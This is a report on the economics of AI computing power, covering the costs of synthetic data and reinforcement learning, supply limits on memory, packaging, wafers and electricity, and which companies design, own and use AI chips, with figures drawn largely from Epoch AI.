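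In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2026), a model with 8 billion parameters rewrote each of 164,000 web documents 32 times. A 300-million-parameter model trained on a mix of the rewrites and the originals performed as well as it would have with 1.48 times as much real text. Inserting generated explanations into the documents instead raised this figure to 1.80. At 708 tokens per rewrite, the rewriting took about 6 × 10¹⁹ operations, not counting the work of reading the originals, which is ten times as many as training the smaller model for 16 epochs on the real text.

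Synthetic text can also save computation. *It's All Training* (2026) describes SYNTH, a corpus of almost 80 billion tokens that the company PleIAs and university researchers generated from 58,698 Wikipedia articles and some smaller sources. Their model with about 600 million parameters scored 4.7 points below Qwen3-0.6B on multiple-choice tests and 0.7 points below on open-ended ones, after training on less than a hundredth as many tokens. Generating the whole corpus with a 12-billion-parameter model, the size of the one that wrote the questions, would have taken about 1.9 × 10²¹ operations, and training 0.6 × 10²¹. Training Qwen3-0.6B took about 50 times as many operations as both combined.

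Much of this saving comes from other people's training runs, because SYNTH's generators started from existing models and learned from the outputs of a frontier model. A frontier developer can't save compute this way because it has no better model to learn from. The SYNTH models also did badly on tests of broad web knowledge, which a few tens of thousands of articles can't supply. Repeatedly training models on their own output can make text increasingly uniform, although mixing in human text reduces the problem.

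Villalobos and colleagues concluded that images and video would add too little data to prevent a bottleneck. Counting 30 tokens per image or second of video, they estimated the stock at about 300 trillion tokens for images and 1,350 trillion for video. At that rate, an hour of video is 108,000 tokens, so training on it takes as much computation as training on a book of 86,000 words, while a speaker says perhaps 9,000 words in an hour. Private messages and closed social media might hold another 2,000 trillion tokens of text, but using them would violate users' privacy.

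### The cost of a useful example in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem, a program scores the attempt, and training makes successful attempts more likely. This suits mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers. The method needs problems instead of text, and the model generates its own training examples.

DeepSeek trained V4 partly with a method called GRPO, in which the model attempts each problem several times and the program compares each score with the group's average. If all the attempts succeed or all fail, the comparison provides no training signal. The following estimate uses V4-Pro's 49 billion active parameters and assumes 16 attempts per problem, 10,000 tokens per attempt, and a mix of successes and failures on half of the problems.

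1. Generating 160,000 tokens takes 2 × 49 billion × 160,000, or 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations.
2. Only every second problem is useful, so generation takes 3.1 × 10¹⁶ operations per useful problem.
3. Training on the useful problem's 160,000 tokens takes 6 × 49 billion × 160,000, or 4.7 × 10¹⁶ operations.

The total is 7.8 × 10¹⁶ operations per useful problem, as much as pre-training on 270,000 tokens of ordinary text. About 120 million such problems would take as much computation as V4-Pro's pre-training.

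Harder problems take more compute. If the model succeeds in only one attempt in a thousand, a group of 16 attempts contains a success 1.6% of the time, so the developer has to generate 63 groups on average to get a useful one. The compute required then rises 13-fold, and nearly all of it goes to generation.

Operation counts understate the number of chips needed, because memory limits how fast a chip can generate text. Suppose a chip reaches 40% of its peak speed in training but only 12.5% in generation. In the original example, generation then takes about two-thirds of the chip time, although it accounts for only 40% of the operations. Moving from collected text to synthetic text and reinforcement learning therefore makes training more like inference and raises the value of chips with fast, large memories.

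### Demand from use

According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used about half of its compute for inference in 2025 and the other half for research and development, which includes training. In 2024, research and development took the larger share. OpenAI's total capacity about quadrupled from the end of 2024 to the end of 2025, so its capacity for inference probably grew more than fourfold.

The split limits how much a shortage of text can affect demand for compute. Epoch AI also estimates that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. If that was still true in 2025, final runs used less than a quarter of its compute. A shortage of text that stopped final runs from growing would not affect the rest, except for experiments meant only to prepare larger runs.

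Inference demand depends on the number of tasks, the tokens per task and the operations per token. Models that reason at length before answering use more tokens per task. An answer of 500 tokens preceded by 9,500 tokens of reasoning takes 20 times as many operations as the answer alone, not counting the extra work of comparing tokens in a longer text. Agents use even more tokens per task, since an agent that takes 100 steps of 1,000 new tokens each processes 100,000 new tokens.

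The number of agents the world's chips can support depends heavily on the model. Epoch AI puts the upper bound for the near future at almost 2 billion, assuming the agents run on cheap models. OpenAI has around a billion users, so even this bound would allow only about two agents per user.

### Efficiency gains and total demand

Each task is also getting cheaper. Epoch AI found that the cost of inference at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. According to Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4*, DeepSeek-V4-Pro needs 27% as many operations per token as its predecessor and 10% as much cache memory at a context of a million tokens. These savings might suggest that the world will soon need fewer chips.

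Fortune (2026) presents some evidence for this view. Data from Ramp, a corporate spending platform, show that the price American businesses pay per million tokens has fallen rapidly, and Fortune reports no sustained rise in the price of AI compute after new models come out. This is evidence against investors who assume that demand is close to unlimited. But the price per token would also fall if chips and models became more efficient, so it is a poor measure of how many chips buyers want. The rental price of a chip would be a better test.

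Customers' bills, however, have grown while token prices have dropped, because agents, coding and research tasks use so many more tokens, according to OODA Loop's *Cutting-Edge AI Was Supposed to Get Cheaper. It's More Expensive Than Ever*. Similarly, *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that a given benchmark score became much cheaper to reach, but the cost of running the benchmarks stayed flat or rose because developers used larger models and longer reasoning to get better scores.

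OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. If it had served the same requests at the same quality, and its costs had fallen at the slowest rate Epoch AI measured, its inference bill would have dropped to a ninth. The number of people who use AI almost daily has more than doubled, but that is far too little to make up the difference. Most of the growth must come from more tokens per person, better models and research.

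So far, total demand for compute has risen as AI has become cheaper, though lower prices may not have caused all of the increase. Models also became more useful, and companies bought some of the capacity for expected customers who may not come. The effect should also differ between uses. People speak for only so many hours a day, so once transcription is good enough, a more efficient model reduces the number of chips it needs. Software development and research have no such obvious limit, and a cheaper agent can make it worthwhile to try ten approaches instead of one.

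## What limits how many AI chips can be made

Every AI chip needs a processor die, several stacks of memory and time on a packaging line, and a handful of suppliers control all three. Whichever is scarcest limits how many chips can be made. In late 2024 that was packaging, and by the second half of 2025 it was memory.

### From wafer to data centre

A designer such as Nvidia or Google sends its plans to TSMC in Taiwan, which prints them on discs of silicon called wafers and cuts each wafer into dozens of processor dies. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the processors' high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and ship it to TSMC.

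TSMC then mounts the dies and memory stacks side by side on a thin layer of silicon full of wiring, a step it calls CoWoS. Ordinary packaging can't make the connections dense enough. Server makers build the finished packages into racks with networking and cooling, and the racks need a building with enough electricity.

| Step | Suppliers | How soon more capacity can arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Processor dies | TSMC, with about 90% of leading-edge capacity | First half of 2028 for the latest factory in TSMC's plans |
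| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027 |
| Advanced packaging | Mostly TSMC, with some at ASE, Amkor and Intel | At least seven to nine months for the equipment alone |
| Data centre | Many developers and power companies | About two years for a one-gigawatt site |

The factory date comes from 聯合新聞網's *整理包／「掌握每一個機會」產業景氣風向球 台積電法說會八大重點一次看* (2026), a Taiwanese summary of TSMC's October earnings call. The waiting time for packaging equipment comes from Chen (2026), *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*. The two-year figure for a data centre comes from an article in the Turkish newspaper Dünya, *Yapay zekânın gücü 7 ayda ikiye katlanıyor*, and is only a rough guide.

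Much of the wait for a chip factory comes after construction. TSMC has finished the building for its second Arizona factory and is installing the machines, but it does not expect to start production there until the third quarter of 2027.

### How Epoch AI measured the shortages

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates how much of the world's supply of each input went into chips by Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI starts with the number of chips each company sold and adds unsold stock, including some chips that export rules blocked from sale. It dates the demand for inputs earlier than the sales, because a die leaves the factory about ten weeks before the finished chip is sold and packaging starts about eight weeks before the sale. Finally, it calculates how many wafers and how much memory the chips required, allowing for parts that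 fail, and divides each amount by the total supply.

The supply of wafers can be estimated from TSMC's accounts. TSMC's revenue from 3-nanometre (nm) wafers was $8.0 billion in the last quarter of 2025, or 400,000 wafers at an estimated $20,000 each. If TSMC makes 90% of such wafers, the world total was about 445,000. For packaging, Epoch AI uses analysts' reports of TSMC's capacity, and it measures high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by the dollar value of the market.

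| Quarter | Four designers' share of CoWoS packaging | Four designers' share of HBM |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 98% | 64% |
| Q1 2025 | 99% | 85% |
| Q4 2025 | 84% | 97% |

TSMC eased the packaging shortage by expanding capacity from about 39,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to 66,000 at the end of 2025. Since then, the four designers have taken 80% to 85% of the supply. Memory became scarcer at the same time, partly because newer chips hold much more of it. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, compared with 80 for the H100.

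The four designers used only about 11% of the world's leading-edge wafers, because phones, computers and networking equipment need them too. An AI chip company that was short of wafers could therefore outbid a phone maker, but by late 2025 it could get more HBM only by taking supply from other AI chip companies.

The exact percentages are uncertain. Epoch AI warns that its packaging figure for early 2025 and its HBM figure for late 2025 depend heavily on assumptions about timing. In March 2026, it estimated the four designers' share of packaging in 2025 at above 90%, but its later estimate is 87%. Its annual figures still agree well with other analysts' figures. For example, it estimates that Nvidia used 69% of the world's HBM in 2025, and the market research firm TrendForce puts the share at 68%.

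### Memory as the main cost

Components for the four designers' chips cost $52 billion in 2025, up from $22 billion in 2024, and HBM accounted for most of the increase. The table combines this spending with Epoch AI's estimates of each component's share.

| Component | Spending in 2024 | Spending in 2025 | Share in Q1 2024 | Share in Q4 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | $12.1 billion | $31.5 billion | 52% | 63% |
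| Processor dies | $3.1 billion | $7.0 billion | 14% | 13% |
| Packaging | $4.0 billion | $8.3 billion | 19% | 15% |
| Other parts | $2.8 billion | $5.3 billion | 15% | 9% |

Components make up a small part of an AI chip's price. Epoch AI estimates that the components of an Nvidia H200 cost $3,480, and its sales data assume a selling price of $25,000. If high-bandwidth memory makes up 60% of the component cost, doubling its price would add about $2,100, or 8% of the selling price. Makers of phones or game consoles can't absorb such an increase as easily, which helps explain why AI companies get the memory when it is scarce.

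The spending figures also suggest that some of the growth in 2025 will be hard to repeat. The four designers' HBM spending rose 2.6-fold, nearly as much as world sales of AI computing capacity, which rose 2.7-fold. The HBM market itself grew only 1.9-fold, from $18 billion to $35 billion. The designers covered the difference by raising their share of the market from about 66% to 90%, and they can't raise it much further. (These figures are in dollars, so changes in price affect them too.)

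Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) describes the whole AI boom in similar terms. Chip factories could switch existing capacity to AI when demand took off, but such advantages eventually run out.

### Memory contracts in late 2026

SK Hynix said in October that customers were asking for more than twice as much HBM as it could ship, according to Nexithon Technologies' *SK hynix sold out its memory through 2029* (2026). Long-term contracts with 14 customers cover more than half of its planned production for 2027 and 2028. Counting orders still under negotiation, SK Hynix has sold its output through 2029. Including those orders overstates firm demand, since negotiations can fail and buyers in a shortage have a reason to ask for more than they need. But SK Hynix's operating profit was 80% of its quarterly revenue, which is hard to achieve unless customers are short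 of memory.

The other suppliers are in a similar position. In August, Han (2026) wrote in *2027 memory capacity reportedly sold out as buyers quietly lock in supply* that memory makers had completed much of their negotiations over 2027 capacity. La Nación's *La producción mundial de chips de memoria para 2027 ya está vendida* (2026), which draws on reporting by the same Taiwanese outlet, says that all three HBM makers had already sold all their capacity for that year. It adds that manufacturers expect to meet only 60% of demand at the end of 2027.

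HBM consists of stacked DRAM, the type of memory in phones and computers, so manufacturers can still make more of it by diverting capacity from ordinary products. The chairman of ADATA, a Taiwanese hardware company, expects HBM and AI servers to take nearly 70% of all DRAM capacity in 2027. That would leave just over 30% for all other products, so manufacturers would have less capacity to divert in later years.

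Buyers are trying other ways to get more memory. Major customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and EUV machines. Nvidia lowered the HBM bandwidth of its Vera Rubin platform by 13%, which lets it accept more of the memory that suppliers make.

### Packaging capacity

TSMC doesn't publish its packaging capacity, so the figures below are analysts' estimates up to 2025 and forecasts after that.

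| End of year | CoWoS wafers per month |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 |
| 2026 | 90,000–130,000 |
| 2027 | 180,000–200,000 or more |
| 2028 | 220,000–260,000 |

The higher figures for 2026 and 2028 come from TecnoAndroid's *TSMC CoWoS* (2026), which cites reports in the Taiwanese press. The lower figures for 2027 and 2028 come from 聯合新聞網's *TPU、AWS 需求強勁 法人上修台積電 CoWoS 產能預估*, which describes a brokerage report.

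Demand seems to be growing just as fast. *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* (Wang, 2026) reports that TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, called capacity "extremely tight" in July. The research firm DIGITIMES expects TSMC's customers to need 2.165 million CoWoS wafers in 2027, according to 聯合新聞網's *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍*. If capacity rises steadily from 130,000 wafers a month to 200,000 over the year, TSMC can process 1.98 million, about 9% below that forecast.

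Some of the work is therefore going to other packaging companies. DIGITIMES expects ASE and Amkor to do similar work on 466,000 wafers in 2027, 5.5 times as many as in 2026. Much of this work will be for server CPUs from AMD and Nvidia, which leaves more of TSMC's lines free for AI chips.

As chip packages get bigger, fewer fit on each packaging wafer, so the number of chips doesn't rise in proportion to the number of wafers. *TSMC's details next-gen CoWoS roadmap* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) gives the maximum package size as 5.5 times the largest area that a lithography machine can print in one step, rising to 14 times in 2028. By area alone, a standard wafer has room for about 15 packages of the current maximum size but fewer than 6 of the future one. Each larger package holds more processor dies and memory, so the wafer can still provide more computing power. But assuming a constant package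 size can make a forecast of the number of chips far too high.

### The move to 3-nanometre wafers

Leading-edge wafers were the easiest input to get in 2025, but they are becoming harder to get. Google's TPUv7 already uses TSMC's 3 nm process, and Nvidia is moving to it with its Rubin chips. By Epoch AI's figures, the four designers used roughly 380,000 wafers in 2025, about 10% of the world's 3 nm and 5 nm supply. If all of those had been 3 nm wafers, they would have made up 27% of the 3 nm supply. That share is somewhat too high, since a 3 nm wafer holds more transistors and fewer would have been needed, but demand for AI chips has also grown a lot since then.

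The four AI chip designers will be competing mainly with Apple, which probably used more 3 nm wafers in 2025 than all of their AI chips did combined. In September 2026, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported shortages of 3 nm wafers, 2 nm wafers and packaging. Nvidia and Apple still had most of the capacity, but TSMC had allocated additional 3 nm wafers to Annapurna Labs, Amazon's chip designer.

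The 3 nm process brought in 33% of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high*, up from 28% at the end of 2025. The brokerage report predicts that in 2027 TSMC will fall 15% to 20% short of demand and charge about 10% more for AI wafers. The report recommends TSMC's shares, so the broker has a reason to be optimistic about demand. The shortage matters much more than the price increase, which would add less than $70 to each die if a $20,000 wafer yields 30 usable dies.

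TSMC plans to invest $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). It expects to more than double its 2 nm capacity in 2027, but its new 3 nm factories in Tainan and Japan won't start production until 2028. In the longer run, ASML may not be able to supply enough chipmaking machines. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, predicts in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, a March 2026 interview, that this will be the main limit by 2030.

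### Electricity and local opposition

A modern AI chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load. DIGITIMES expects companies to ship 26 million high-end AI chips for cloud data centres in 2027. Running them all at once would take about 26 gigawatts, not counting cooling and other equipment. In late 2025, the world's AI data centres had a total capacity of a few tens of gigawatts, which Epoch AI compares to the peak demand of New York State.

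Better efficiency only slows the growth in demand for power. If each year new computing capacity grows 2.5-fold and chips become 40% more efficient, the electricity needed for each year's new chips grows about 1.8-fold.

Experts disagree on how serious a limit electricity is. Jouppi and colleagues at Google write that new data centres already struggle to get enough power, while Dylan Patel thinks that expanding the supply in the United States will not be a problem. Buyers who sign memory contracts for 2028 presumably expect to have enough power to run the chips. But chip sales don't show whether power is short, because a company can buy chips and store them until its grid connection is ready.

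Local residents can also delay a site. Satariano, Mozur and colleagues report in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* that hundreds of large data centres are under construction and that many communities have protested against them. Residents worry about electricity prices, water and the environment, and data centres were becoming a major political issue in the United States before the November 2026 midterm elections. The owner of a blocked project has to find another site, perhaps abroad, and may lose a year or more of the chips' useful life, but factories can still make as many chips.

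### Do custom chips add to the world's computing power?

Google and Amazon buy from the same factories as Nvidia. When memory is the limit, every HBM stack that goes into a TPU is one that Nvidia can't use. A custom chip therefore adds to the world's computing power only if it does more useful work with the scarce input:

change in total computing power = share of the input moved × (relative work per unit of input − 1)

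If a company moves 10% of the supply to a chip that does 30% more work per unit of supply, total computing power rises by 3%. If the new chip does the same work per unit, the total stays the same and only who owns the computing power changes.

The table applies this to electricity, using the power ratings and conversion rates in Epoch AI's sales data.

| Chip | Power | H100-equivalents per chip | H100-equivalents per kilowatt |
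|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 700 W | 1 | 1.4 |
| Google TPU v6e | 380 W | 0.93 | 2.4 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 500 W | 0.67 | 1.3 |

Moving a tenth of the power from H100s to TPU v6e chips would raise total computing power by 7%, while moving it to Trainium2 would lower the total slightly. But the H100 is about two years older than the TPU v6e. Nvidia's B200, released in 2024 like the TPU v6e, does roughly three times as much computation per watt as Nvidia's A100. That works out at about 2.4 H100-equivalents per kilowatt, about the same as the TPU v6e, so the TPU has no clear advantage per watt over the Nvidia chip of its own generation.

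The result for memory is similar. Google's Ironwood delivers 2.3 H100-equivalents with 206 gigabytes of HBM, or about 11 H100-equivalents per terabyte. Nvidia's B300 delivers about 2.5 with 288 gigabytes, or just under 9 per terabyte. Using a tenth of the world's HBM for Ironwoods instead of B300s would raise total peak arithmetic by about 3%. At the recent growth rate, new capacity grows by that much in about 12 days.

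Even this 3% may not be a real gain, because a chip with less memory automatically does better on this measure. For agents with long conversations, the extra memory is useful in itself. On Epoch AI's index for such work, a GB300 equals eight H200s with only twice as much HBM as one H200, so it does about four times as much work per gigabyte. Nvidia designed both chips, and improvements of this size matter far more than who designed the chip.

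Custom chips can add more to the supply of computing power if they avoid the scarce inputs. Amazon's Trainium3SR uses SRAM instead of HBM but needs more processor silicon, so it helps only as long as wafers are easier to get than HBM. Amazon plans to have Intel package some of its Trainium3 chips from the first half of 2027, and Google plans to use Intel's technology for its TPU v9 in 2028. TecnoAndroid reports estimates that Intel's packaging capacity in 2027 will equal 15,000 to 20,000 CoWoS wafers a month, about a tenth of what TSMC should have by the end of that year.

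Over several years, large orders for custom chips can also persuade suppliers to build more factories. Nvidia's orders have the same effect, so custom chips increase total supply only if they bring in demand that would not otherwise have gone to Nvidia.

### How fast computing capacity is growing

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, when companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Since 2024, it has grown about 2.5-fold a year, doubling every nine months, according to Epoch AI. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips, which had not appeared in its sales figures by July 2026.

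The installed base follows a different path. The simplified example in the table starts with one unit of capacity sold in 2022, leaves out chips sold before then, and applies these growth rates.

| Year | Capacity sold | Growth in sales | Installed base at year's end | Growth of the base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1 | – | 1 | – |
| 2023 | 6 | 6-fold | 7 | 7-fold |
| 2024 | 15 | 2.5-fold | 22 | 3.1-fold |
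| 2025 | 37.5 | 2.5-fold | 59.5 | 2.7-fold |
| 2026 | 93.8 | 2.5-fold | 153.3 | 2.6-fold |

For a while after the 2023 surge, the installed base of chips grows faster than sales, because each year's sales are large compared with the old stock. The two growth rates then converge. Real figures fit this pattern fairly closely. The base tripled in 2025 and grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026.

Epoch AI's earlier and widely quoted estimate was a doubling every seven months, or 3.3-fold growth a year. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds* describes this as the growth of total computing capacity, but the estimate comes from a trend fitted to quarterly sales since 2022. That trend averages the surge of 2023 with the slower growth that followed, so the nine-month figure is a better guide to recent years. Over three years, 3.3-fold annual growth gives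 a 36-fold increase, while 2.5-fold growth gives a 16-fold increase.

None of these rates describes the number of chips. Satariano and colleagues apply the nine-month doubling in computing power to the world's roughly 20 million AI chips and get about 200 million by the end of 2028. But the computing power of each chip has risen about 1.6-fold a year, so total computing power can grow 2.5-fold a year with only about 1.6 times as many new chips each year. DIGITIMES forecasts 26 million high-end chips in 2027, which also makes 200 million by the end of 2028 look very unlikely.

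### Rental prices in 2026

The price of renting a chip should show whether supply is keeping up with demand, but most large rentals are private contracts, so outsiders see only part of the market. In March 2026, Dylan Patel argued that an H100 was worth more than it had been three years earlier. Computer hardware usually loses value as it ages, and if new chips give buyers 30% more performance per dollar each year, a three-year-old chip should have lost more than half its value.

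His interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, put the cost of renting AI computing power at $10 billion to $13 billion per gigawatt a year. If an H100 with its share of the servers and cooling takes 1.4 kilowatts, twice the chip's own rating, renting one would cost between $1.60 and $2.10 an hour. The price in an actual H100 contract could differ considerably, because much of the capacity companies now rent uses newer chips.

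An old chip can hold its value because new ones are scarce, or because better models earn more money on the same hardware. The memory contracts suggest that scarcity is at least part of the reason. Fortune reported that compute prices showed no sustained rise after new models came out. That is compatible with scarcity, because the rent for an ageing H100 should have been falling steadily if there were enough chips.

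## Who ends up with the computing power

AI computing power looks more or less concentrated depending on whether you count the companies that design the chips, make them, own them or use them. The table shows the largest company in each group.

| Level | Largest company | Its share | Share of a wider group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia | 66% of computing power shipped in late 2025 | 87% together with Google |
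| Manufacture | TSMC | About 90% of leading-edge wafers | – |
| Ownership | Google | About 25% at the end of 2025 | 71% for five hyperscalers |
| Use | OpenAI | About 11% of chips in operation at the end of 2025 | 38% for five developers |

Voronoi's *Ranked*, a chart of AI chip sales, covers five chip designers. In the last quarter of 2025, Nvidia shipped 2.96 million H100-equivalents, Google shipped 976,000, and AMD, Amazon and Huawei shipped between 132,000 and 226,000 each. Google's output was about a third of Nvidia's, and newer estimates suggest the ratio has risen only slightly. Broadcom shipped Google TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 23 million H100-equivalents in the whole year, or nearly 6 million in an average quarter.

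Manufacturing is the most concentrated level, and custom chips have changed it least. A company that replaces Nvidia GPUs with TPUs gets a different designer and seller but still depends on TSMC and the same three memory makers.

### The companies that own the chips

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google alone had the equivalent of about 5 million Nvidia H100 chips. TPUs accounted for almost 4 million of these, with a range of 3.1 million to 4.5 million, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies had just over 5% of the world's total, not counting smuggled chips. CoreWeave, the largest company that specialises in renting out AI chips, had about 4%.

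Epoch AI assigns all TPUs to Google and all Trainium chips to Amazon. Nvidia doesn't publish a list of its buyers, but it says that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue, and analysts have estimated how much each of them buys. Epoch AI combines these figures and checks the result against the companies' capital spending. For 2025, it estimates that Microsoft accounted for about 21% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, Meta 13%, Amazon and Google 9% each, and Oracle 7% to 8%. Hyperscalers pay 5% to 10% less than smaller buyers, so they get slightly more chips than their share of the revenue suggests.

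Custom chips account for much of the hyperscalers' lead. The five companies own around 60% of the computing power in Nvidia's chips but 71% of the computing power in all AI chips. Custom chips probably also explain part of the rise in their share since 2024. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), Google had 916,000 H100-equivalents in TPUs at the end of 2024 and 3.7 million a year later, which works out to roughly 14% and 19% of the world total. However, without TPUs Google would have bought more GPUs, and its share might have been nearly as large.

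The hyperscalers' share may not keep rising, since Nvidia said its growth in the quarter to January 2026 came mainly from other customers. Ownership is also becoming harder to assign, as Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) shows. Investors have committed $34.5 billion in loans to a separate company that buys TPU systems with a capacity of more than 1 gigawatt and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic controls how these chips are used, but neither it nor Google owns them. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the chips sold, and it covers most of the lenders' losses.

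### The developers that use them

Epoch AI has estimated how much computing power five frontier developers used for research, training and inference in December 2025. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, makes Grok and now belongs to SpaceX.

| Developer | Estimate (millions of H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Share of chips in operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 10% |
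| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 4% |
| Total | 6.13 | – | 38% |

The shares in the last column are percentages of the 16 million H100-equivalents estimated to be in operation. Chip companies had sold about 20 million by then, but Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) assumes that a chip starts work about three months after its sale. If the delay is six months, only 12 million were in operation and the five developers' share rises to 51%. The 51% is somewhat too high, because a longer delay would also mean that DeepMind and Meta had fewer working chips than the table shows.

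The estimates differ a lot in quality. For OpenAI, Epoch AI converts the 1.9 gigawatts the company disclosed into chips by assuming that its mix of GPUs matches Nvidia's sales. As a check, Epoch AI divides OpenAI's $16.3 billion of cloud spending by typical rental prices and gets 1.64 million H100-equivalents, which is very close to the first estimate. The estimate for Anthropic starts from 1.4 gigawatts, a figure from a memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors. Because a competitor's guess is weaker evidence, Epoch AI gives the Anthropic estimate a proportionally wider range.

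DeepMind's figure depends on several guesses. Perhaps 69% of Google's chips were running, or 3.4 million H100-equivalents. Google's finance chief has said that its cloud business gets about half of the company's machine-learning capacity. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models used 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half, which averages to 46% of the running chips, or about 1.6 million H100-equivalents. Meta's figure also depends on a guess. Nobody outside the company knows how much of its capacity goes to recommending posts and adverts, so Epoch AI assumes about half.

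These five developers therefore probably used less than half of the world's AI chips. Recommendation systems take up a large part of the rest, as do smaller developers, companies running open models, and AI for images, robotics and biology. Nobody has published a full breakdown.

The ranking has probably changed since December 2025. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion in 2026, or $12.5 billion in an average quarter, so Anthropic was spending about 80% as much, up from 42% in 2025. SpaceXAI, by contrast, now rents out capacity. Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year.

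OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 18% of the chips in operation at the end of 2025. In May, Epoch AI thought both could roughly quadruple their computing power in 2026. If they do, and the world total grows 2.6-fold as it did in the year to June, their combined share will be about 28% by the end of this year.

### Do custom chips concentrate computing power or spread it?

Only very large buyers can recover the fixed cost of a custom chip, and they also get the best terms. Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind's computing power costs less than $1 an hour per H100 equivalent, because Google pays neither Nvidia's margin nor a cloud company's. Cloud customers on long contracts paid about $1.30 to $1.60 an hour for Nvidia chips in August 2025. By these figures, DeepMind gets at least 30% to 60% more computing power for the same money.

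Google also decides how many TPUs other companies can have. When chips are scarce, renting TPUs to competitors leaves fewer for DeepMind.

But Google does rent out a great deal of computing power, and outside developers such as Anthropic can benefit from custom chips too. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's Trainium2 made up 52% of Anthropic's capacity, measured by power, at the end of 2025, with a range of 35% to 70%. Anthropic also rented Google's TPUs. It spent 42% as much on cloud computing that year as OpenAI, which mostly uses Nvidia chips, but ended the year with 68% as much computing power. Cheap custom chips are one possible reason. Another is that much of Anthropic's capacity arrived late in the year, so it added little to that year's bill.

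The planned deliveries are much larger. Broadcom expects to supply Anthropic with 5 gigawatts of chips in 2027 and another 10 gigawatts in 2028, and OpenAI with more than 5 gigawatts in its 2028 financial year, according to Futurum Group's *Broadcom Q3 FY 2026*. CRN reports that Broadcom's Hock Tan told investors that AI developers will run their own data centres. Tan has a commercial interest in that forecast because Broadcom sells chips to these developers, and Anthropic and OpenAI would both have to keep growing very fast to pay for the planned deliveries.

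Custom chips appear to have reduced concentration in some ways and increased it in others. They have clearly weakened Nvidia's position in chip design, since Google's TPUs alone made up more than a fifth of the computing power shipped in late 2025. But they have so far favoured concentrated ownership, because Google and Amazon still own nearly all of their chips. This effect should shrink if Anthropic's leasing arrangement becomes common. Custom chips have also helped at least one developer without its own fleet of chips to compete with OpenAI and Google.

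Custom chips have helped smaller companies much less than the largest developers. A developer that contracts for gigawatts of computing capacity can bargain with Google, Amazon and Nvidia at once, but a small company usually rents whatever its cloud provider has left. Anthropic depends on Google and Amazon for most of its chips, and Google is also a direct competitor.

### Why cheaper computing helps both small and large developers

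Custom chips are one of several things that make it cheaper to train a model of a given quality. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why this has two effects on who can do what. They write a model's performance as

performance = f(g(investment))

The function g turns money into operations and improves as chips get cheaper. The function f turns operations into performance and improves as researchers find better training methods. When either improves, a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. Any given budget, including the largest, also buys better performance, which they call the performance effect.

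The cost of training a model to a given level of performance can fall very quickly. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed it could match GPT-3's performance for a tenth of that.

Suppose costs keep falling tenfold every two years, and a new capability takes $1 billion to reach today. A large developer spends $1 billion on training, a startup $10 million, and a university group $100,000.

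| Year | Cost of today's new capability | Developers that can afford it | What the large developer's $1 billion buys, at today's prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | Large developer | $1 billion |
| 2 | $100 million | Large developer | $10 billion |
| 4 | $10 million | Large developer, startup | $100 billion |
| 8 | $100,000 | All three | $10 trillion |

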